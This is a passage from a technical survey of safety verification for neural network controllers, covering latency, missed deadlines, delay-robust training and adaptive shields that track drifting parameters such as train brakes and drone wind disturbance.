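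The robot arm in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* takes about 5 milliseconds per decision on a graphics card. This figure and the 76 to 80 milliseconds above are measurements, so neither is a guaranteed maximum. Pearce and colleagues' method does not apply to an ordinary PC running an operating system and a standard learning package, because that setup does not meet the method's conditions.

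### Why faster control was harder to verify

More frequent decisions usually improve control because each one uses newer data, but they can also make verification harder, as ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) found in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*.

The example is an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s. A network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A fixed formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Since nobody can list every image a camera might take, a second network replaces the camera. It generates an image of 8 by 16 grey pixels for each position and heading, so the results apply only to generated images.

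The researchers divided all the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a program calculated which cells the aircraft could be in one step later. It then worked backwards from the runway's edge and marked every cell from which the aircraft might leave the runway. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell will stay on the runway indefinitely.

| Decisions per second | Share of cells proved safe |
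|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous control | 84% |
| Continuous control, wider error margins | 83% |

The 0 percent means that the method could not prove, for any starting cell, that an aircraft with 100 decisions a second stays on the runway. The aircraft may still stay on it.

The cause is an error that the analysis adds at every step. Suppose a vehicle moves towards the centre line at 0.3 to 0.7 m/s, the cells are 0.2 m wide, and the vehicle starts in the cell from 1.0 to 1.2 m. With one decision a second, it is between 0.3 and 0.9 m from the line after the first step, so every cell it can reach is closer than the one it left. With ten decisions a second, it is between 0.93 and 1.17 m away after the first step, and part of this range lies in the original cell. The program records only whole cells, so it must count the vehicle as possibly anywhere between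 1.0 and 1.2 m again. The same happens at every later step, so the program never proves that the vehicle arrives.

Small errors in the other direction are worse. Suppose the vehicle can also move outwards by a millimetre in one decision. From the outer edge of its cell, it can then enter the next cell, and the program has to add the whole of that cell to the calculated set. After ten decisions the vehicle can have moved out by a centimetre, but the set has grown by ten cells, or 2 m. At a hundred decisions a second, the set grows by 20 m every second. Narrower cells would help, but to make up for a step a hundred times shorter, the taxiing study would need cells a hundred times narrower in both dimensions, or about 164 million cells.

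For continuous control, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues use a piecewise linear abstraction of the controller. Within each cell, they replace the network with a linear formula that gives the steering command for any position and heading, plus a margin for the difference between the formula and the network. The aircraft and controller then become a single set of differential equations, which an existing reachability tool can solve over a longer time step. The program rounds to whole cells once per time step, no matter how often the controller acts. The formula also preserves the connection between state and command.

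To find the formula for a cell, they simulate the aircraft from random points in the cell, draw a region around the start and end points, and enlarge it as a precaution. They fit the formula to the network's outputs in that region and set the margin from the largest differences between the two. If the calculated motion leaves the region, they enlarge the region and try again.

The margin comes from samples, so it could be too small. The researchers checked it with two neural network verifiers, which reached no verdict for about 80 percent of the cells. Most queries to one of them were unfinished after 12 hours. In the other cells, the verifiers usually confirmed the margin, but in a few the network exceeded it by around 5 percent. Widening all the margins by 10 percent reduced the safe area only from 84 to 83 percent. Still, the result for continuous control depends on margins that the verifiers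 could not confirm for most cells.

The proof also idealises control as continuous, so it does not cover a computer that makes ten decisions a second. Even a proof for exactly ten decisions a second would not cover a computer that sometimes takes 110 milliseconds instead of 100. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues point out that real controllers run at neither a perfectly fixed nor an infinite frequency, and they leave variable frequency to future work. In principle, the program could calculate each step for a range of periods and keep every cell reachable under any of them. This would add possible cells at each step, so it would probably shrink the safe area further.

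### Guarantees for any delay

Latency can make a stable machine unstable. Suppose a controller moves a tool towards a target at a speed, per second, of five times the distance it measures. With latency τ, the distance x follows

x′(t) = −5 x(t − τ)

where x′ is the rate of change of x. Up to a latency of about 74 milliseconds, the tool can approach the target smoothly. Above that it overshoots, because it is still reacting to a distance it has already covered, but it settles in the end. Above about 314 milliseconds, each swing is larger than the last. Halving the factor from 5 to 2.5 doubles both limits, so a slower controller tolerates more latency.

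A stability proof for this tool therefore needs an upper limit on the latency. *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (Montazeri and Siami, 2025) describes a class of systems for which the proof needs no such limit. Everything in these systems except the network is linear, so the rate of change of each state is a weighted sum of current states, delayed states and the network's delayed output. The network must output 0 when the measurement y is 0, and over a stated range of y its output must stay between the lines γ₁y and γ₂y.

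Their example has three states and a network whose output lies between −3y and −2.44y. If the three states start out equal and remain so, the equations reduce to one:

x′(t) = −5 x(t) + 9 x(t − τ) + network output

Here the measurement y is three times the delayed value of x. Without the network, the delayed term is stronger than the damping term −5x, so x grows. The network contributes between −9 and −7.32 times the delayed value, so the delayed terms total between 0 and 1.68 times that value.

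If x starts positive, it stays positive, because at zero the damping term would vanish and the delayed influence could only push x up. This property, called positivity, rules out the overshooting that makes the tool unstable. If x has never been above 1, it cannot rise above 1, because at 1 the damping pulls it down at a rate of 5 while the delayed influence pushes it up at a rate of at most 1.68. The argument holds whether the delay is a millisecond or an hour.

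For several states, the same reasoning takes the form of conditions on matrices. A₀ contains the influence of current states on one another and A₁ that of delayed states. B describes how the network's output enters the system, and C how the states produce the measurement. Montazeri and Siami require that

- no current state pushes another one down, so A₀ has no negative entries off its diagonal,
- B and C have no negative entries,
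- A₁ + Bγ₁C has no negative entries, so that the delayed influence stays non-negative even when the network reacts most strongly,
- the system with the matrix A₀ + A₁ + Bγ₂C, which combines all influences at the network's weakest reaction, is stable.

Checking the example took about 0.05 milliseconds. An established method, which solves a much larger optimisation problem and has to run again for every delay, took 2.22 seconds for one of two settings and could not certify the other.

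The main limitation is that few machines meet the third condition. In the example, the network's strongest reaction exactly cancels the delayed influence of the states, and even an output of −3.1y would violate the condition. The condition allows the network to cancel a harmful delayed influence but not to exceed it. If only the controller is delayed, there is no such influence to cancel, so the condition rules out any corrective reaction from the network. That excludes the tool above and any other machine that depends on delayed corrections for its stability.

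Recovery can also become very slow. If the network in the example reacts as weakly as the conditions allow, a disturbance halves every 0.2 seconds without delay, but only about every 10 seconds with a delay of 16 seconds. A formula for recovery speed in Montazeri and Siami's proof gives a halving time of about 6 seconds for the delayed case, which is too short. Their conclusion that the state eventually returns to zero does not depend on this formula, but it does not establish that the state meets a requirement such as "within 2 s".

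The theorem also assumes a constant delay, which excludes jitter. Strictly speaking, it also excludes a regular digital controller, because the age of the data behind a command rises while the controller holds the command and drops when the next one arrives. The argument for the single equation never uses that assumption, so an extension to varying delays seems plausible.

### Allowing a few missed deadlines

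Some controllers can miss an occasional deadline without harm. A weakly hard constraint (m, K) allows at most m misses in any K consecutive control periods.

Suppose a controller has a period of 100 milliseconds and misses at most two updates in any five periods. If a new command does not arrive in time, the machine keeps carrying out the old one. A command that takes effect at 0 milliseconds can stay in effect through missed updates at 100 and 200, until 300, when the next command must arrive. At its top speed of 2.4 m/s, the racing car would travel 0.72 m in those 300 milliseconds, on a track 1.5 m wide. If the measurement behind the command was already 40 milliseconds old when the command took effect, it is 340 milliseconds old when the next command replaces it.

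If a controller with a 100-millisecond period can miss at most two deadlines in any five periods, it can hold a command for 300 milliseconds twice a second, because a pattern of three punctual commands and two misses can repeat indefinitely. With at most two misses in any hundred periods, the longest hold is still 300 milliseconds, but it can occur only once every ten seconds.

A proof for every control period up to 300 milliseconds covers both cases. In the highway rule, raising T from 100 to 300 milliseconds would add 6 m to the required gap at 30 m/s. An analysis that counts the misses can be less conservative. If at most two of any five consecutive commands can miss their deadlines, then at least three on-time commands must follow two misses in a row.

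*SAW* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool for such an analysis. The tool divides the safe states into cells and calculates where each cell can lead in one period, both when the command arrives on time and when it is missed. It combines these steps to find all cells from which no permitted pattern of misses over K periods leaves the safe region. It then repeatedly removes cells that can lead outside the remaining set after K periods, until no more need removing. A system that starts in any remaining cell stays safe indefinitely under the permitted patterns.

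The tool restarts its count of misses after each block of K periods. If the limit is two misses in any five consecutive periods, the analysis also covers four misses in a row where two blocks meet, which the limit forbids. This makes the analysis more cautious than necessary, but still sound.

In one test with a period of 0.2 seconds and at most two misses in five, the tool took 73 seconds to prove that two state variables starting between −1 and 1 always stay between −3 and 3. It took between 5 seconds and 12.5 minutes on each of the six benchmarks, which have only one or two state variables. When the grid was too coarse, the tool failed to verify one of the starting sets.

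After a missed deadline, SAW sends a command of zero instead of holding the previous one. With a zero command, the racing car could drive straight on in a bend. Which response is safer depends on the machine, and a proof that assumes one response does not apply to the other.

All six benchmarks use short formulas as controllers, not neural networks. The method only requires the set of places a cell can lead in one period, which a reachability tool for neural networks could in principle compute. The number of cells would still limit the method. With 50 divisions per variable, two variables give 2,500 cells, but the 12-variable aircraft model from Kochdumper and colleagues' comparison would give more than 10²⁰.

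Someone also has to show that the computer keeps to the limit on misses, and drift makes this difficult. Even the drop from 42 to 40 MHz takes the racing car's execution-time bound past its deadline. The network does almost the same work for every input, so if one decision is late, most of the others probably will be too. The number of misses could then jump from none in five to five in five. Weakly hard constraints are less suited to a lasting slowdown than to brief disturbances, such as another program occasionally taking up the processor.

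### Training with random delays

For large robot policies, the evidence on timing comes mostly from experiments. Many of these policies learn by reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries actions and receives rewards. The standard theory assumes that the current observation and the next action are enough to predict what happens next. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) explains how delays break this assumption. Two robots with identical delayed camera images may be in different places, because they have carried out different commands since the images were taken.

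The most direct remedy is to add past states and commands to the policy's input. This works for delays with a known upper limit, but each additional step of delay enlarges the input and slows learning. A recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one decision to the next, can learn its own summary of the past but is harder to train. Developers can also vary the delay at random during training so that the policy does not rely on a single value.

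Wang and colleagues use random delays to train policies that predict a whole block of actions at once. The robot carries on with the old block while the model computes the next one, so the first few actions of the new block are for moments that have already passed. During training, they repeatedly draw a random delay, leave out the actions at the start of the block that fall within it, and score the policy only on the rest. In operation, the policy receives an estimate of the current delay.

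In 12 simulated tasks, the original policy succeeded in 83 percent of runs without delay and 45 percent with a delay of four control periods. The retrained policy succeeded in 89 percent without delay and 78 percent with it. The retraining combined random delays with practice on the policy's own predictions and a second training objective. Leaving out the lost actions accounts for much of the gain. With the four-period delay, it raised the success rate to 64 percent, compared with 43 percent for a policy that had the same additional parameters but ordinary training.

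A real system has to estimate its delay and may get it wrong. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding errors to the delay value given to the policy while the true delay stayed the same. In one test, the value was randomly one period too low, correct or one period too high. In another, the value also jumped to the maximum in 10 percent of cases. The table gives the average success rates in simulation.

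| True delay (control periods) | Correct value | Off by up to one period | With additional jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.7% | 86.6% | 82.0% |
| 1 | 86.0% | 83.7% | 79.6% |
| 2 | 83.2% | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 74.6% | 71.8% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 75.7% | 75.7% |

The losses stay below 8 percentage points. They almost disappear at a delay of four, presumably because four was the maximum in these tests, so an estimate that jumped to the maximum was correct. The table shows that the policy copes with wrong estimates of the delay, but it doesn't cover jumps in the delay itself.

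On the real robot, where latency does vary, Wang and colleagues deliberately set the latency estimate wrong, from one control period too low to two too high. This caused one or two additional failures in ten trials. In most of these, the estimate was too high and the robot paused until it reached the time limit of 300 control periods, or 20 seconds. Wang and colleagues attribute these timeouts to the limit itself rather than to instability, but they would still violate a requirement to finish within 20 seconds.

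They also argue that moderate jitter hardly affects the policy, because it receives the delay as a whole number of control periods and the latency would have to change by more than 67 milliseconds to alter that number. But a smaller change is enough if the latency starts near a multiple of the control period. The measured latency ranges from 122 to 140 milliseconds and two control periods last about 133, so a change of a few milliseconds can alter the number.

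The robot arm in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* worked with about 40 milliseconds of total latency, but not when its network took 60 milliseconds to compute. Training varied the simulated motor delay by up to two steps, but not the total latency. The researchers give no success rates for the slower network and report no computing times between 5 and 60 milliseconds, so performance could begin to suffer anywhere in that range. The threshold probably also differs from task to task.

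### Why such tests are not proofs

Wang and colleagues ran 30 trials per method for each of their three main robot tasks. Even 30 trials without a failure would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true failure rate of almost 10 percent. It would take about three million trials without a failure to show with the same confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million.

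More trials would not help if the delays in the test follow a different pattern from those in operation. In the simulation, each false value was drawn independently. If one value in ten jumps to the maximum, five jumps in a row occur about once in 100,000 sequences of five. A congested network or an overheated processor can easily produce five long delays in a row, because the cause persists. The order of the delays can matter as much as their size, as with the spring that is stable at every constant stiffness but not when the stiffness changes in step with the motion.

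The training also requires the developer to choose a maximum delay in advance, and Wang and colleagues warn that the policy may fail unexpectedly if the real delay exceeds it. A busier network or a slower processor could push the delay past that maximum months after the tests, even if the policy has not changed.

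## How can a safety guarantee follow a parameter that drifts?

A train that measures its own braking could keep a short distance while its brakes are good and a longer one once they have worn, instead of always allowing for the worst case.

Repeating a proof after every measurement is usually too slow. Engineers can instead prove safety once, with the braking rate left as a symbol, and let the system supply its value during operation. That value has to be a lower bound, not a best guess. If the best guess is 0.9 m/s² and the true value is equally likely to lie above or below it, a rule that uses 0.9 overestimates the braking rate half the time.

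### A proof with a place for measurements

Feng and colleagues build shields in this way. In one of their train models, a learned driver commands an acceleration u, anywhere from full braking at −B to full power at A. The train's actual acceleration is

θu + φ

where the factor θ and the offset φ are unknown constants. With θ = 0.9 and no offset, the brakes deliver 90 percent of what the driver commands.

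The shield uses a lower bound L on θ and an upper bound H on φ. Full braking slows the train at a rate of at least LB − H, and the shield uses this minimum rate to calculate the stopping distance. It also needs an upper bound on θ, because if the engine responds too strongly, the train gains more speed in a cycle than the driver commanded. With B = 1 m/s², L = 0.8 and H = 0.05, the minimum braking rate is 0.75 m/s² and the stopping distance from 20 m/s is 267 m. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.9 and 0.02, the stopping distance falls to 227 m.

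Before deployment, the engineer has to prove that

- the invariant implies safety, so a train that satisfies it has not passed its stopping point,
- every control cycle preserves the invariant,
- the rule always permits at least one action,
- a tighter bound can never make the invariant false,
- every rule for calculating a bound from measurements gives a correct bound.

The fourth condition ensures that a state the shield classified as safe remains safe as new knowledge arrives. It holds for the train because tighter bounds can only increase the braking that the shield assumes. Feng and colleagues had to prove 32 such statements for their four case studies. KeYmaera X proved 27 of them automatically or with trivial help, and the others take an experienced user less than an hour.

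### Turning noisy measurements into a bound

The train can measure its acceleration, but each measurement contains a random error. To estimate θ, the shield uses two measurements made under different commands and divides the difference in acceleration by the difference in command. Suppose the train measures 0.95 m/s² under the command 1 and −0.85 m/s² under the command −1. The estimate is 1.8 / 2 = 0.9, and the unknown offset cancels out.

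If each error has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², the estimate's standard deviation is about 0.07. For a lower bound that is wrong at most once in a million times, the shield must subtract 4.75 standard deviations from the estimate, which leaves only 0.56. Averaging a hundred such pairs reduces the deduction to 0.034 and raises the bound to about 0.87, which is much more useful.

The shield deducts this risk from its budget, the tolerated probability of failure. Feng and colleagues prove that if the model of the train and its sensors is correct, the system stays safe indefinitely with a probability of at least one minus the full budget. When the budget runs out, the shield keeps its current bounds.

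A separate program, which may also be learned, decides which measurements to combine and how much of the budget to use. It has access to the time and place of each measurement but not the result, and the shield can use each measurement in only one control cycle. Without these restrictions, a driver that benefits from a permissive shield could learn to discard unfavourable measurements. The guarantee holds even if the program makes a bad decision and wastes the budget.

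### Four case studies

All four case studies are simulations.

- In Sisyphean Train, a train has to stop within 100 m before a station on a hill whose slope it does not know. It can accelerate or brake at 4 m/s² and decides once a second.
- Versatile Train changes the track from one episode to the next, so the program that manages the budget has to cope with unfamiliar slopes.
- In Crossing the River, a robot must find a bridge at night with a lamp that works only within 5 m.
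- In Revisiting ACAS X, an aircraft must avoid another one that may or may not follow the rules for avoiding collisions.

The table compares an unshielded controller with two shielded ones. The fixed shield always assumes the worst case, while the adaptive shield uses measurements. Scores are averages over three training runs, and the last two columns count crashes of the unshielded controller.

| Case study | Score, unshielded | Score, adaptive shield | Score, fixed shield | Crashes in training | Crashes in testing |
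|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sisyphean Train | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| Versatile Train, uneven track, precise sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 | 0 |
| Versatile Train, even track, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| Crossing the River | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
| Revisiting ACAS X | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

Neither kind of shield allowed a crash. The fixed shield assumes the worst about the bridge's position, so it cannot permit a crossing anywhere. The robot using it never crossed the river and scored −5.0, losing 0.1 points at each of 50 steps.

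In the aircraft case, evidence that the other aircraft follows the rules comes from a radio call after 5 seconds and from its flight path after 10. Each source wrongly indicates compliance in one in 10,000 cases. The error budget for an encounter is one in ten million, so neither source is enough alone, but two independent sources are both wrong in only one in a hundred million cases. Each source also misses a tenth of the compliant aircraft, so requiring both means the shield can recognise at most 81 percent of them.

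Feng and colleagues also ran the case studies with larger budgets. On the even track with the noisy sensor, a budget of 0.1 per episode led to 124 crashes over at least 4,000 training episodes, for which the guarantee would have allowed 400 or more. A budget of 0.001 led to an average of 0.3 crashes per training run, and budgets of 0.00001 or less led to none.

These results agree with the theorem, but the simulators use the same equations and noise assumptions as the proofs, so they do not test what happens if the model is wrong. The shields added an average of 0.4 to 2.4 milliseconds per step in unoptimised code. A guarantee with a maximum control period T would need the worst-case time instead.

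### When an old bound becomes false

The budget theorem treats every unknown as a fixed number or a fixed function. None of the four case studies includes brakes that weaken during an episode. If the braking factor can fall, the method has a serious weakness, because the shield replaces a bound only when the new one is tighter.

Suppose measurements on new brakes established that θ is at least 0.9. With B = 1 m/s² and no offset, the shield allows a train at 20 m/s to accelerate for another second only if at least about 266 m remain. A year later θ has fallen to 0.8. New measurements correctly support a lower bound of, say, 0.77, but the shield keeps 0.9 because it is the tighter bound. A train that accelerates with 266 m left then overshoots its stopping point by about 31 m.

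Feng and colleagues mention an earlier method that has the same difficulty. It starts with a finite list of possible models and removes those that contradict the observations. If observations of new brakes rule out the model with weak brakes, that model stays off the list even after the brakes wear down.

The simplest remedy is to reset the shield's bounds and risk budget at the start of each episode, as in three of the case studies. Conditions may then change between episodes. A train could reset its shield before every trip, but the risks would add up across trips. With a budget of one in ten million per trip, 10,000 trips have a combined risk of up to one in a thousand. The remedy also assumes that the brakes stay the same throughout a trip, which is reasonable for wear but not for brakes that overheat on a long descent.

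### Loosening a bound at the right speed

When a quantity changes during an episode, the shield must loosen its bound by itself. Feng and colleagues do this for the slope of the track. Let f(x) be the extra acceleration that the slope causes at position x, positive where the track runs downhill. The engineer supplies a maximum F for the whole track and a maximum k for the change in f per metre.

The shield keeps a number y that is always at least as large as f at the train's current position. The value of f can rise by at most k per metre, so at a speed of v metres per second it can rise by at most kv per second, and the shield raises y at that rate. When a new measurement gives a smaller upper bound on f, the shield lowers y to that bound.

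The shield must also allow for the track ahead. In Sisyphean Train, the brakes deliver 4 m/s², F is 3 m/s² and k is 0.0025 per second squared. If the whole track were as steep as F allows, a train at 30 m/s would decelerate at only 1 m/s² and stop within 450 m. If y is 0.1 m/s², f can rise by at most 1.125 m/s² over the next 450 m, so it cannot exceed 1.225 m/s². The train therefore decelerates at 2.775 m/s² or more and stops within about 162 m.

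In the aircraft case, bounds loosen with time. The other aircraft can change its vertical speed by at most 3 m/s every second, so a speed measurement that is 5 seconds old needs an extra margin of 15 m/s. Feng and colleagues do not give a similar rule for brakes, but their construction suggests one. Suppose the braking factor was at least L at time t₀ and falls by at most r per second. At a later time t it is then at least

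L − r(t − t₀)

With L = 0.9 and r = 0.001, the bound after 100 seconds is 0.8. If a train at 20 m/s is to accelerate for another second, the required distance rises from about 266 m to 296 m.

Even 296 m is slightly too short, because the brakes keep weakening while the train stops. The stop takes about 27 seconds, during which the factor can fall to about 0.77. Allowing for this raises the distance to about 300 m.

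A proof can handle this in the same way as the slope. If the factor can never fall below 0.5, a stop from 21 m/s takes at most 42 seconds. Over that time and the one-second cycle, the factor can lose at most another 0.043, so it stays at or above 0.757 and the train needs 312 m. The invariant holds through each braking cycle because every second of braking removes at least one second from the longest possible remaining stop, so the lower bound on the factor at the end of that stop never falls.

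The shield cannot determine r from measurements alone, because they show how fast the brakes have weakened so far but do not limit how fast they may weaken next. The brake manufacturer or the railway has to justify the rate, for example with tests on hot brakes and inspection records. A rate of 0.001 per second might suit brakes that overheat on a descent. Ordinary wear is far slower. A loss of 0.1 over 1,000 hours is about 0.00000003 per second, which makes no difference during a stop. No realistic rate covers a burst brake hose, so sudden failures need a separate safeguard.

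### How old may a measurement be?

Drift also changes how the shield should combine its measurements. Averaging more of them reduces random error but brings in older data. For example, a train measures its braking factor once a second on a long descent, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The factor falls by at most 0.001 per second. The allowed risk of one in a hundred million per bound requires deducting 5.6 standard deviations for random error. The table shows how much the shield has to subtract from the average measurement.

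| Measurements combined | Deduction for age | Deduction for noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.089 | 0.093 |
| 43 | 0.021 | 0.043 | 0.064 |
| 200 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.119 |

The best choice is 43. If the brakes could weaken only a tenth as fast, it would be about 200.

The results for Versatile Train show a similar effect. On the uneven track with the precise sensor, a fixed policy that updated the bound at every step scored 9.6, and one that updated it every 20 steps scored 8.5. On the even track with the noisy sensor, the 20-step policy did better, scoring 8.7 against 6.4. A learned policy scored 9.1 in both settings, beating both fixed policies on the even track but only the 20-step policy on the uneven track.

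A drifting parameter also uses more of the risk budget. A good bound on a constant never needs replacing, but a bound on a drifting quantity gets worse until the shield uses some of the budget to compute a new one. If each update uses one in a hundred million, a total budget of one in a million allows 100 updates, which last 72 minutes at one update every 43 seconds. After that, the bound falls until it reaches the guaranteed minimum, and the shield must again assume the worst case for the train.

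The shield could instead allow less risk at each update than at the one before, so that the total never exceeds the budget. If the risk allowed at the nth update is proportional to 1/n², the millionth update must tolerate 8.8 standard deviations of noise instead of 5.6. That increase is modest in theory, but no test of a real sensor could confirm that its errors still follow the assumed distribution so far out. Averaging does not remove the error either if the sensor has drifted and always reads too high.

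### Learned estimates of a hidden parameter

The train shield needs a formula that includes the unknown quantities. For many robots, nobody has a formula that shows how mass, friction and damping affect every movement. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) learn a replacement from data in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*.

Their model, a function encoder, consists of several neural networks g₁ to gₖ that together predict the robot's next state from its current state s and action a:

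next state = b₁g₁(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a)

The networks are the same for every robot and stay fixed after training. Only the coefficients b₁ to bₖ depend on the hidden parameters. The system calculates them from recent movements by least squares, choosing the values that minimise the total squared prediction error. This is fast because the system solves only k equations, however many movements it has recorded.

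A very simple version for a train could predict the speed one second from now as the current speed plus b times the commanded acceleration. If a full-braking command of −1 m/s² reduces the speed from 20 to 19.1 m/s in that second, b is 0.9. In a real function encoder, a coefficient need not correspond to a single physical quantity such as the braking factor.

The shield does nothing as long as the robot is far enough from any hazard. Closer in, it

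1. draws several possible actions from the learned policy,
2. predicts the next state for each action,
3. calculates how far the robot would then be from the hazard and subtracts a margin for prediction errors,
4. picks at random among the best actions that still have a positive distance, or, if there are none, takes the action with the highest score.

Adaptive conformal prediction sets the margin from recent prediction errors so that about 2 percent of errors exceed it. If no action has a positive distance, the shield still has to select one, and it may be unsafe.

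Kwon and colleagues tested two simulated robots on four tasks each. Gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training, and from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5 in the test, which also had more obstacles. Kwon and colleagues report that the shield, combined with a training method that discourages risky actions, gave a consistently good balance of few violations and high scores. Two of the comparison methods also had few violations but scored lower, and the others varied widely. The comparison methods had the advantage of receiving the true values of the hidden parameters. Each method had only three training runs, and none was tested on a physical robot.

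The guarantee is much weaker than that of a parametric proof. It limits the average share of time steps with a violation to

δ + ε(1 − δ)

Here δ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds the margin, and ε, a number between 0 and 1, reflects how often the shield finds no safe action. With δ = 0.02 and ε = 0, the limit is 2 percent unsafe steps, which at ten decisions a second is an average of one every five seconds. If ε is 1, the limit is 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing. Because the limit applies to an average, the unsafe steps could all come in a row, so it cannot replace a requirement such as "stop before this point".

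The theory assumes that the hidden parameters stay constant within an episode. The system collects data for the margin during the first 100 steps and applies the margin only afterwards. If the braking factor falls during an episode, least squares combines data from before and after the change. With equal numbers of similar movements recorded at 0.9 and 0.8, the estimate is 0.85, which is too high for the current brakes. The margin will grow with the prediction errors, but only after they have occurred.

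Changes in latency are a particular problem because the function encoder predicts from only the current state and action. If the motor starts to respond two steps late, the next state depends on an earlier action that the model does not receive, and no choice of coefficients can fully correct for this. The larger margin may still keep the robot away from obstacles.

The shield also adds computing time. In the car robot's button task, it took effect in 27.5 percent of steps and raised the average running time of an episode from 4.18 to 5.63 seconds. If all the extra time falls on those steps, each takes more than twice as long as a step without the shield, and the longest computing times come when the robot is closest to a hazard.

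### Barrier functions that adapt in flight

A drone in gusty wind has to update its model during flight rather than between episodes. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) does this and uses a control barrier function to keep the drone safe. The function limits the commands that a controller may issue, unlike a barrier certificate, which proves a property of a given controller.

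For a drone flying towards a wall, the barrier function is its distance h from the wall in metres, and the condition might limit its approach speed to h metres per second. At 2 m it may approach at 2 m/s and at half a metre at 0.5 m/s, so it never reaches the wall. If the wind pushes it towards the wall at an estimated 0.3 m/s, with an error of at most 0.2 m/s, the controller must allow for 0.5 m/s of wind, so at 2 m it may command at most 1.5 m/s. If the only known bound were that the wind adds at most 1 m/s, the controller could command no more than 1 m/s at that distance.

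Pan and colleagues' controller uses a more elaborate version of this condition because a drone's motors directly change its acceleration, not its speed. A hundred times a second, the controller searches for the command closest to the desired one that still satisfies the condition for every disturbance within the error bound. A neural network estimates the disturbance and learns from new flight data twice a second. Another program updates the error bound ten times a second, weighting recent errors more heavily. Because these programs run separately, slow learning does not delay the control loop.

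The network can start without training data, whereas an earlier method for flight in strong wind needed about 12 minutes of recorded flights. In an experiment, a 38-gram drone flew a figure of eight between two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind.

The method allows the disturbance to change with time. Its guarantee depends on smoothness assumptions, which limit how sharply the drone's dynamics and path can change. A wind that builds up gradually fits these assumptions better than a load that drops off suddenly. Someone has to justify the assumptions for each machine, just as they would the maximum wear rate of a brake.

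The wall example shows why the speed of adaptation matters. Suppose the wind jumps from 0.3 to 1 m/s when the drone is 2 m from the wall, and the estimate and error bound stay the same. The controller keeps reducing its command and finally tries to back away, but the drone hits the wall after about 1.6 seconds. An error bound that adapts within a few tenths of a second would probably prevent this. If the wind jumped when the drone was half a metre away, there would be only 0.7 seconds before impact.

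The error bound also holds only with a chosen probability for each prediction. With a 1 percent chance of error and 100 commands a second, about 60 commands a minute would rely on a bound that is too small. Most of these errors would be harmless, because a slightly wrong estimate does not immediately crash the drone. The risk over a whole flight therefore differs from the 1 percent risk per prediction.

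### Changing the controller, or checking it again

Adaptation can also change the controller. Kwon and colleagues' policy takes the estimated coefficients as an input, so it acts differently whenever the estimates change. These changes can make the system unstable even if it is stable at every fixed setting, as with the spring whose stiffness varies.

Limiting how fast the settings may change can prevent this. Suppose that at every fixed setting, some measure of the machine's distance from its target shrinks by 10 percent per cycle. The measure may differ from one setting to the next, so a change of setting can increase it. If a change of size Δ increases it by a fraction of at most 5Δ, then each cycle multiplies it by no more than

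0.9 × (1 + 5Δ)

The distance keeps shrinking as long as Δ stays below about 0.022. A limiter that allows changes of at most 0.02 per cycle would therefore preserve stability.

The limiter also slows the controller's response. If the right setting suddenly moves from 0.9 to 0.5, the limiter needs 20 cycles to get there, or 2 seconds at ten decisions a second, and the controller uses the wrong setting until then. The limit therefore suits slow drift. Even if the controller remains stable, the machine may not stay clear of an obstacle while the setting is catching up.

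Where no symbolic proof exists, a system could repeat its verification during operation with up-to-date values. Feng and colleagues note that methods which analyse safety at runtime mostly guarantee it only for a limited period. The measured values can also go out of date while the check is running. Suppose a network check takes 20 minutes, about as long as the two aircraft checks that Teuber and colleagues' networks passed, and a new check starts as soon as the last one ends. Each result then has to remain valid until 40 minutes after its measurement, because it takes 20 minutes to produce and is not replaced for another 20.

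If the control period can grow by 1 millisecond a minute, a check that starts when the period is 100 milliseconds must cover periods of up to 140 milliseconds. A check that takes 5.5 hours, as the slowest of the aircraft checks did, would have to cover periods of up to 760 milliseconds.

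## Why are timing parameters hard to find inside learned models?

The train's shield can use a measured braking factor because its proof contains a symbol for that factor. A neural network that has learned to predict the train's motion has no such symbol. Even if it predicts every stopping distance correctly, an engineer who inspects its weights will find that none of them is the braking rate.

A machine's physical parameters, such as delays and time constants, change with wear, while a network's weights stay the same until someone retrains it. A latent code, such as the coefficients of the function encoder, is a short list of numbers that a network calculates from recent observations and commands, so it can change during operation. If a joint becomes stiffer, its friction changes at once, the latent code may change after a few movements, and the weights do not change.

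### Same output, different timing

Many motors and heaters behave roughly like a first-order system, whose output x moves towards a level that depends on the input u:

x′(t) = (K u(t) − x(t)) / τ

The gain K determines the level at which the output settles, and the time constant τ determines how quickly it gets there. After a sudden change of input, the output covers about 63 percent of the distance to its new level in τ seconds.

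Suppose K is 2 and the input has been 1.5 for a long time. The output is then constant at 3, whatever the value of τ. A motor with τ = 0.5 s and one with τ = 2 s produce identical recordings, so τ can't be determined from them. Longer recordings of the same kind would not help, and neither would a larger network. If the input jumps to 2, the outputs begin to differ immediately, and one second later the first motor's output is 3.86 and the second's is 3.39.

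Ordinary operation often resembles the steady case, because most controllers keep a speed or temperature constant. Slow changes reveal more, but they can show only the combined effect of two parameters. Suppose a motor does nothing for d seconds after a command and then responds with time constant τ. If the command rises steadily, the output lags it by d + τ. The table compares two motors with the same lag.

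| | Motor A | Motor B |
|---|---|---|
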